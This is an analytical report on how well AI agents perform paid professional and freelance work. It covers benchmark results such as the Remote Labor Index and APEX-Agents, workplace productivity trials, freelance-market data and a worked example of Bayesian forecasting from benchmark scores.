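Task writers could test their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response, which made the tasks harder for AI. A score of 24% therefore probably understates the share of ordinary banking, consulting and legal tasks that an agent could do.

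Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% in February. Comparing later scores requires care because a July 2026 version of the test environment added financial data services, and the public leaderboard uses the latest version with each model at its maximum reasoning effort. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used the June version at default effort and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

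### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed for much wider coverage. They used the O*NET database to divide digital work into 55 fields and found tasks for every one. By their classification, GDPval has tasks in 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index in 14. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned them into tasks that a program can grade.

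Tasks in Agents' Last Exam need a checkable answer. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, but would accept a request to recreate an existing game in a particular editor, because a program can compare the map and the characters with the original. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of the open-ended design work that makes up a large part of the Remote Labor Index.

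GPT-5.5 did best on the 152 public tasks, scoring 24.0% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Fable 5 scored 22.0% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and Fable 5 completed 34.3%, but neither completed any in the hardest group. GPT-5.5 had solved 82% of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but it scored 23.3% on the 105 tasks here that an agent can attempt from the command line.

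In these results, GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by only two percentage points, or about three tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's success rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. Fable 5's large lead on freelance work therefore did not mean it was far better at paid work in general.

The harness explains some of the differences between scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13.2% in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another programming tool. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model still mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness, provided the harnesses were well made. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex.

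In about three quarters of its failures in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the professional software the job required. Sun and colleagues blame a lack of specialised knowledge. If they are right, training on more professions could help a lot, even without better general reasoning.

### Why the scores disagreed in February 2026

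GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although it ran at a different reasoning setting on each. Different models held the records, GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two, but that explains very little of the gap between the record scores.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test very different work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and end in a document or spreadsheet. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index end in an animation, a 3D model or a piece of music, and models were much weaker at these. The judging method can't explain most of the gap between the two results, because in both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

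Brand and Burnham also thought that the first freelance tests had understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use free alternatives. One harness steered them towards a video generator that rendered text badly, so the text in their videos was bad too. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI later gave Claude Opus 4.5 more software and a much longer time limit, but it still scored only 3.75%, so these limits weren't the main problem, at least for that model.

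GDPval and APEX-Agents are harder to reconcile, because both consist mostly of office work and the APEX-Agents tasks are shorter. The gap is partly because Mercor's experts made their tasks difficult for AI and surrounded them with irrelevant files. The marking was also stricter. Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria but completed only 24.0% of the tasks. Even 39.5% is far below 74%, so strictness can't explain the whole gap. An agent marked against a checklist also gets no credit for making fewer mistakes than a person would, whereas on GDPval that can be enough to win.

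Brand and Burnham suspected that the APEX-Agents harness also limited the models' performance. It gave them 79 tools, many of them wrappers around standard programming tools that the models could already use.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's report on its own system, treats the two office tests as complementary. GDPval measures the quality of finished work across many occupations, and APEX-Agents measures whether an agent can keep working across many files and applications. If so, 74% and 30% could both be about right. The average of all three scores, 36%, is not a meaningful estimate.

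### Long projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time increased. This counts against another reason Brand and Burnham had given for the low scores, that the projects take people so long. It was natural to assume that models do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizon depends on that assumption.

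A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving video game, but current agents can't do either. Yet agents can finish in minutes some illustrations and programs that would take a person many hours. When a test mixes such different kinds of work, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed.

The finding is limited because even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, which leaves few successes in each group. The freelancers also reported their own hours. Longer projects may also be a different mix of work from shorter ones. If they include more of the work that suits AI, long animations could be harder than short ones without this showing in the overall figures.

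Nobody can convert Fable 5's 15.8% into a time horizon, and a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee success on a one-hour job of another kind. The finding also counts against the idea that AI will take over short freelance jobs first and long ones much later.

### How much of the rise came from the models

The top freelance score rose from Manus's 2.5% to 3.75% with Claude Opus 4.5 and then to 4.17% with Opus 4.6. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published three more results: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

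Some early reports, including one in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluation covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the team could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. These percentages fit 35 successes out of 218, and the later figure of 15.8% fits 38 out of 240. That would mean three successes among the missing 22, about the same rate as before.

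The margin of error matters more than this correction. With 240 projects, it is 4 to 5 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's success rate on similar projects could easily be from 11% to 20%.

The setup had changed too. The newer agents had better harnesses, more time, a critic and bigger budgets. Scale Labs lists a budget of $30 per project for the original tests, while the newer tests allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Harnesses had made a difference even in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 1.7% using a command line and 0.8% using a mouse and keyboard, although the gap was only two projects.

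The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher, a gap too large to be due to chance. Its bigger budget probably helped little, if at all, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text and the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them.

That leaves the 5.8 points between Manus's 2.5% and Opus 4.8's 8.3%, or about 44% of the total rise. The models, harnesses, time limits and budgets all changed, and the critic was new, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require running an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one. Fable 5's 7.5-point lead may also depend on the new setup, because a stronger model may make better use of a critic's comments.

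### A judge that was too generous

The automated judge that overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold was an agent that opened both the AI's work and the professional's in the appropriate software, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety had tuned it by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as people had. It overrated Claude Opus 4.8 as well:

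| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. The judge's ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the judge's results implied that GPT-5.5 did more than five times as well as the older models, while human evaluators found that it did nearly twice as well.

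The Center for AI Safety explains that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture came from an image generator, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape, and agents are still bad at using that sort of software. Another, simpler reason may be that the judge matched people's overall acceptance rate on older models without accepting the same projects. If it was partly responding to polish, it would have seemed accurate until models learned to produce polished but wrong work.

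Automated marking seems to work better when there are definite facts to check, as on APEX-Agents. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' 71% agreement with each other, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. Writing a detailed checklist for each freelance project wouldn't solve the problem, because work can meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, as Mazeika and colleagues found when they tried this early on.

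### What a perfect score would mean

Brand and Burnham argue that AI could get top scores on these tests without automating whole professions. Each task comes with clear instructions, and the agent works alone and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI mastered the tests, people would delegate more of the hands-on work and spend their time planning and checking, as many programmers already do.

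Before designing APEX-Agents, Mercor asked 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spent their time. Core professional work took up 47%, and the rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that passed every APEX-Agents task would cover less than half of their week. However, some of the meetings happen only because several people share the core work, and might not be needed if an agent did it.

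Patwardhan and colleagues consider a way of working in which a professional tries the model first and does the task personally if the result is no good. With a single attempt, the average time per task is

time = c + (1 − p)T

where T is how long the professional takes alone, c is the time needed to check the AI's work, and p is the chance that it is acceptable. The model saves time if p is greater than c/T. On a 7-hour task that takes an hour to check, a model that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 4.5 hours. On a 29-hour freelance project with the same hour of checking, even Fable 5's 15.8% would bring the average down to about 25 hours. But if a task takes 1.4 hours and checking takes half an hour, a success rate of 24% makes the work slower. The calculation assumes that the professional notices every fault and can't reuse any part of a failed attempt.

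Brand and Burnham's conclusion is less convincing for freelancers than for office staff. For someone who sells logos or floor plans, the project is most of the job, and the rest is finding clients and discussing changes. If AI could do nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index at a lower price, many clients would have no reason to hire a person for such projects. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that a self-contained brief is more realistic for freelance work than for office work.

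Sun and colleagues claim much more for their own test, writing that high enough scores would show that AI can do professional work well enough for industry to adopt it. That may be true of the tested tasks, but the test's programs can check only the finished product. A firm would also want to know how the agent deals with a client who changes the brief halfway through.

### Speed and level

The Center for AI Safety puts more weight on how fast its scores are rising than on how high they are. AI still fails most of the freelance projects. Fable 5's engagement ring had crude prongs, and no client would have accepted any of the three pieces of its work that the Center displayed. But a current score goes out of date quickly. The best freelance score was about 4% in February 2026 and had nearly quadrupled by July.

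If the top score gained the same 13.3 points over the next eight months as it did between October 2025 and July 2026, it would reach 29% in early 2027. If the odds of success grew by the same factor as before, about 7.3, it would reach 58%. The data can't show which projection is closer, and both may be too high. Developers can add a critic only once, and they can't keep tripling budgets, since a $150 budget is already three-quarters of the median project's price of $200. The first successes were also on cheap projects, and the expensive ones may be harder.

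Progress has also varied between developers. The Decoder points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, below several older systems. A trend in the top score shows what the best available agent can do, but a particular firm may use a much weaker one.

A success rate near zero can hide progress. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported steady improvement across six AI agents, but it hardly showed in the agents' success rates, which ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. It showed when evaluators compared pairs of AI submissions and judged which was closer to being acceptable. Newer agents generally won, even though nearly all the submissions were failures.

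## What happens when AI is used at work

In tests built from paid work, an AI system usually works alone and a judge evaluates the result. In most workplaces, a person decides what to give the AI, checks what comes back and often finishes the job. The productivity gain from using AI can therefore be larger or smaller than its test score implies. The best measurements of this gain come from programming, because software projects keep a dated record of every change.

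### Trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they already knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Willison (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

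One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who has maintained such a project for years already knows much of what an AI tool has to work out from the code, so the programmers in the study probably had less to gain than most. The tools they used are also now out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. According to Dubach's blog post on AI and productivity, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when using AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

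METR does not trust these figures because many more programmers than before declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer holds back half of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show only 17%.

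METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year before. But in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The refusals show that programmers had come to value the tools but don't prove that the tools saved time, since programmers in the first trial had felt faster while working more slowly.

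### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their output within a year using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for commercial AI tools and set no limit on their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and took no part in the analysis.

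The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Some of the rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

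Even that may be too high, because the developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have begun to work harder in the same month. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet started using AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate the effect because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

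Developers probably didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These records don't measure how much the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and had roughly doubled nine months later. Better models came out during those months, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of practice.

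The gain also depended on the age of the codebase. AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise that could be due to chance. METR's programmers also worked on long-established projects, so the two studies conflict less than "19% slower" and "2.09 times as many" suggest.

Reviewers struggled to keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers looked at rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands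 well enough to maintain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of a developer's 44 monthly pull requests were due to AI, at roughly $60 each. That is cheap compared with a programmer's pay, but it excludes reviewers' time. The company's enthusiasm and open budget made it an unusually good place for AI to succeed, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit rather than an industry average. That limit applies to the tools of that period, and newer ones may do better.

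### Research and laboratory work

Much of a programmer's work has a clear goal and a quick test of success. AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks of that kind, such as making a small language model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score to improve.

The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't yet on the web, so the agents could not look them up. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for graphics chips and full internet access. The original authors then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

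The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed lines of research much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

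The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, where an experienced researcher would have redesigned the experiments. Both final papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it worked on one of the questions in OpenAI's own harness, so the choice of harness matters less than it might seem. The team had not yet tested Fable 5 or Opus 5.

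Laboratory work adds another difficulty because a person has to carry out the AI's advice by hand. Leading models had outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and correcting experiments, which raised fears that the models could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet.

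About 5.2% of the novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, far too few to show whether the models helped or hindered. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible. Experts might have got more out of the models than the novices did. The novices' results are still informative for a forecast about jobs, because an employer who hopes to replace skilled staff with beginners and a chatbot also depends on how well beginners can use it.

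### Small effects on the economy

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers 12 American measures that should change if AI causes explosive economic growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, but it had already been rising for many years and might well be the same without AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't account for, has stayed at its recent level.

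The lab also uses payroll data from ADP, which runs payrolls for one in six American workers. At 25,000 firms, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with 2.0% a year in the least exposed occupations.

The gap is much wider among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, those rates add up to about 12% fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4% of employment at the firms, which is why the overall figures have hardly moved.

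Economists disagree about the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the drop in junior hiring. But the Stanford lab found that young people's employment did worse in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI, and found no such link where they mainly work alongside it. We would expect this if AI were replacing beginners, but it isn't proof.

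Many companies use AI without seeing much change. In a July press release from Upwork (2026), the economist Nick Bloom says most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact. Bloom sits on an Upwork advisory council, and Upwork uses the finding to argue that companies need skilled freelancers to get value from AI.

### Limited ability or slow adoption

One explanation of these modest effects is that AI systems still lack general economic competence. They do some tasks very well but fail too often at the rest for firms to gain much. The other explanation is that firms adopt AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that useful technologies spread slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work. They are also on the team behind the research-agent study, so they had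 a stake in both explanations. The team released its expert reviews so that others could check its judgement.

The effect of AI on the economy is roughly

total effect = share of work where people use AI × average gain where they use it

If AI raises output by 1%, people might be using it for a tenth of all work with a gain of 10%, or for half with a gain of 2%. National statistics can't distinguish these cases, so the 1% figure alone doesn't show how much AI helps with the work it is used for.

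Places where people can start using AI almost at once help show whether slow adoption or limited ability is the main obstacle to larger effects. If it is slow adoption, AI should have large effects there soon after each improvement in the models. If it is limited ability, the effects there should stay small or fall mainly on the simplest tasks, and clients should keep paying people to fix AI's mistakes.

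### Freelance platforms

Freelance platforms are close to ideal for seeing how AI affects demand for work, because clients can switch to it easily. A client who can get a leaflet from a chatbot doesn't post the job, while a company that replaces an employee with AI may have to pay severance, retrain other staff and change its procedures. Hui, who studied Upwork with Reshef, says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace".

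Effects on freelance work appeared within months. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, Hui and Reshef's team studied 92,547 writers on Upwork and found that the release of ChatGPT reduced the number of writing jobs by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million listings from 2021 to 2023, in which listings for the work that is easiest to automate fell by 21% relative to those for manual work. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 had these effects despite being far weaker than today's, so slow adoption can't have delayed the impact on simple writing jobs by much.

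Siddiq and Zhang, at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors. That would make sense if AI had narrowed the gap between excellent and average freelancers, giving clients less reason to pay for the best.

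A 7% fall is small for work that clients could move to AI without asking anyone's permission. It suggests that AI still couldn't do most of this work to clients' satisfaction, which is consistent with the low success rates on the Remote Labor Index. But the 7% is an average for broad categories, and the losses within them may be very uneven.

More recent figures suggest that small, simple jobs are the most affected. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Something other than AI may have caused part of the general decline, so the gap of about ten points is more informative about AI's effect than the 29.3%.

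The pattern was even clearer on Freelancehunt, a Ukrainian platform. Finance.ua's *Українські фрилансери втрачають замовлення* reports, from the platform's own count, that the number of paid projects worth less than 2,000 hryvnias fell by almost 45% in a year. Projects worth between 2,000 and 7,000 fell by 32%, and those worth more than 7,000 fell by 5%. The war complicates the comparison, since it may have hit small Ukrainian clients hardest. But Upwork, where most clients have nothing to do with the war, shows a similar pattern.

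On the Remote Labor Index, AI did not do worse on projects that took people longer. Small jobs may still disappear first, because they tend to be standard work that a client can describe in a sentence and check quickly, whereas someone who pays for a large project often wants a person to work out what is needed.

Clients also hire people to repair what AI produces. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* reports that such listings on Freelancer.com rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. One freelancer spent two to three hours on each card in an AI-generated tarot deck of about 100 images, some with extra fingers or two left feet. These listings are direct evidence of AI's limited ability, because the clients had already adopted AI and found the result unusable. But freelance platforms have an interest in publicising such work, and 10,760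 listings worldwide are few compared with the jobs that have disappeared.

### The study by OpenAI and Upwork

The two companies' joint study from November 2026 has more encouraging results for freelancing. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on a small business site, gives the main figures. Fixed-price AI-related postings had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same narrow category and month. Hourly contracts for AI-related work ran for about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients offered hourly rates that were only 1.5% higher.

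AI-related projects were therefore bigger, but their posted hourly rates were almost the same as those of other projects. Upwork's July press release had said that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. That figure measures earnings rather than posted rates. Still, much of the 34% difference may come from AI work being more common in well-paid fields such as programming.

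These figures describe jobs that clients posted, so they leave out any job a client did with ChatGPT instead. Upwork's average client was spending a record $5,418 by late 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Upwork* (2026), but this average can mislead too, because it goes up when clients with small budgets leave, even if nobody else spends more.

The two companies have a commercial interest in such findings and also do business with each other. Upwork runs much of its operation on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development*. The companies have also planned joint AI training for freelancers, and people can hire through Upwork inside ChatGPT (Yeung, 2026, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*).

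### How well each explanation fits

On freelance platforms, the main obstacle is more likely to be AI's limited ability. Clients moved simple jobs to AI within months and kept paying people for most of the rest. The research agents are an even clearer example, because they had money, time and internet access, and no firm had to reorganise before they could start. They failed because of poor judgement about what good research requires.

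Individual programmers can start using AI in an afternoon, and many did so before it helped them. In METR's first trial, programmers used AI tools that slowed them down but believed the tools had sped them up. Adoption therefore doesn't always lag behind AI's ability, and a survey showing that most programmers use AI is weak evidence of how much they gain from it.

The software company is a better example of slow adoption, even though its managers pushed for AI use and paid for all of it. Its developers took about nine months to double their output, and the company had to change how it reviewed code. Part of the delay was probably due to waiting for better models. But if an eager company needs most of a year to get the benefit in programming, where AI is unusually strong, an ordinary insurer or hospital may need several years with the same tools.

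Unreliable AI and slow-changing firms can each explain flat productivity figures in different parts of the economy, and the two problems can reinforce each other. A firm has little reason to reorganise around an agent that often fails, and an agent that needs close supervision is hardest to fit into a firm that hasn't reorganised. Flat figures alone don't show that AI can't do much, because they include firms that have barely started using it. But slow management doesn't easily explain why clients on Upwork, who have nobody to persuade, still hire people for most large projects.

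If AI's limited ability is what protects those large projects, the decline should spread from $500 jobs to $5,000 jobs soon after AI can do the larger jobs to a client's standard. If clients still hire people after that, they must be paying for something else, such as having a person who will find out what they want and take responsibility for the result.

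## Weighing narrow and broad evidence together

A forecaster may have a mathematics score, a composite index and a freelance success rate for the same model. These results overlap as evidence, because whatever made the model better at mathematics probably raised its composite score too. A forecaster who updates fully on each result counts the same improvement more than once.

### Two indicators and one target

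Suppose a forecaster wants to predict t, a model's success at paid work, from a narrow result a, such as a mathematics score, and a broad result b, such as an average over many tests. All three are in standard deviations from the average of the models compared. The prediction is a weighted sum:

t = w_a × a + w_b × b

The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with a and with b. If the error still tended to rise with a, for example, the forecaster could improve the prediction by giving a more weight. Writing r_ta for the correlation between t and a, and so on, this condition gives two equations:

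r_ta = w_a + w_b·r_ab

r_tb = w_a·r_ab + w_b

Solving them gives the weight of the narrow result:

w_a = (r_ta − r_tb·r_ab) / (1 − r_ab²)

The formula for the broad result's weight is the same, with a and b swapped. The product r_tb·r_ab is the correlation mathematics and paid work would have if they were related only through the broad measure. The narrow result gets weight only for correlation beyond that product.

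In an illustrative case, the mathematics score has a correlation of 0.5 with paid work (r_ta), the broad result has a correlation of 0.8 with paid work (r_tb), and the two results have a correlation of 0.6 with each other (r_ab). Measured correlations between benchmarks are often higher. Without the broad result, the mathematics score has a weight of 0.5. With the broad result included, the mathematics score's weight falls to (0.5 − 0.48)/0.64, or about 0.03, and the broad result's weight is about 0.78. Together they account for 64.1% of the variation in paid work, compared with 64.0% for the broad result alone.

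If we know only that a model is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, we should therefore predict that it is one standard deviation above average at paid work. If its broad score then turns out to be average, the prediction drops to 0.06 standard deviations. If the broad score is +1.2, the value expected from the mathematics score, the prediction stays at 1.

The narrow weight would be negative, about −0.13, if r_ta were 0.4 instead of 0.5. If two models then had the same broad score, the forecast for paid work would be lower for the one that was better at mathematics, because more of its broad score came from mathematics.

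The broad result deserves this much weight only if it is measured reliably. Suppose it comes from a short test with erratic marking, and the noise halves its correlations with everything else, so that r_tb is 0.4 and r_ab is 0.3. The weight on the narrow result is then 0.42, and the weight on the broad result is 0.27.

An old broad score has a similar problem. By November 2026, Fable 5's freelance result was four months old, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of the model. A new mathematics score for Fable 5.2 could be better evidence about that version than Fable 5's freelance score.

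Broad tests also lose their value when nearly all models fail or nearly all pass. In October 2025 only four projects separated the best and worst agents on the Remote Labor Index, so almost any test with a wider spread of scores would have been more useful to a forecaster comparing them.

### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer releases a model that solves far more problems on a new mathematics benchmark than any earlier model. Nobody has tested it on paid work yet.

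The forecaster needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and "it can do real work" is so vague that it hardly could. A better claim is that human evaluators would accept the model's work on at least 30% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, or 72 of 240, in the setup that the Center for AI Safety used for Fable 5. Fable 5's success rate in July was roughly double that of Opus 4.8, and another doubling would be just enough to reach 30%. Another jump of that size between leading models is possible but not certain. Before the announcement, the forecaster gives the claim a 25% chance.

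The mathematics result is impressive but not very surprising. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25% in roughly the first nine months of 2025. They also give two familiar reasons for caution: gains have been most striking where answers are easy to check, and developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks.

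The forecaster assigns probabilities to these rival explanations. If the claim is false, the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the developer trained the model heavily on mathematics. A jump like this would have a probability of 70% with that training and 30% without it, which averages to 50%. If the claim is true, the forecaster puts the probability of the jump at 70%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 70% divided by 50%, or 1.4, and by Bayes' rule the forecast rises from 25% to 32%.

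Those probabilities also depend on how well mathematical ability transfers to other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's composite index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it led Fable 5.1 by only 166 to 164 on the whole index and trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Programming is closer to mathematics than most freelance work is, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a lead in mathematics to guarantee one in animation or floor plans. But this is a reason for choosing 0.7 and 0.5, so using it again to lower the 32% would count it twice.

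Hardly any of the freelance projects consist of mathematics, and the projects cover only part of the work on Upwork. The forecaster should therefore adjust the estimate for most remote work less than the estimate for freelance projects. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1, for example, a 5% chance that the model could do most remote work would become 5.5%.

In January, Epoch AI reports a broader score for the model, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong and colleagues had found that the best models averaged 65% on these tasks in October, and the new model gets 67%. Given the mathematics result, the forecaster puts the chance of so small a gain at 20% if the freelance claim is true and 60% if it is false. The forecast falls from 32% to 13%, which is lower than before the announcement. If the model had scored 80%, a result the forecaster considers 50% likely if the claim is true and 15% likely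 if it is false, the forecast would have risen to 61%.

The order in which the results arrive shouldn't affect the final forecast. If the 67% had come first, with a likelihood ratio of 0.45, the forecast would have fallen from 25% to 13%. For the probabilities to be consistent, the mathematics result would then need a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which would raise the forecast by less than half a percentage point. It moved the forecast by 7 points in December only because no better evidence was available.

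The forecast is about the freelance projects, not Epoch's tasks, so it can be resolved only when evaluators grade those projects. A forecaster can't tell from one outcome whether 13% was right, but can keep a record and check whether about 13 in 100 claims given that probability come true.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Invented numbers can make any method look sensible, so it is worth trying this one on forecasts whose outcomes are known.

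IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon set out to make it an adviser for doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to a University of Texas audit, and ended it before the system reached clinical use. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment advice. IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business in January 2022.

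A quiz clue has one short answer, usually in published text, while a cancer doctor has to make sense of a messy patient record and choose between treatments when the evidence conflicts. In 2011 there was little reason to expect Watson's skill at quizzes to transfer to that work, and nobody had a broad score for Watson in medicine. IBM could reasonably have run a small trial, but the quiz result didn't justify much more, even though later language models have become far better at medical questions.

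Reading tests misled people in the same way. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

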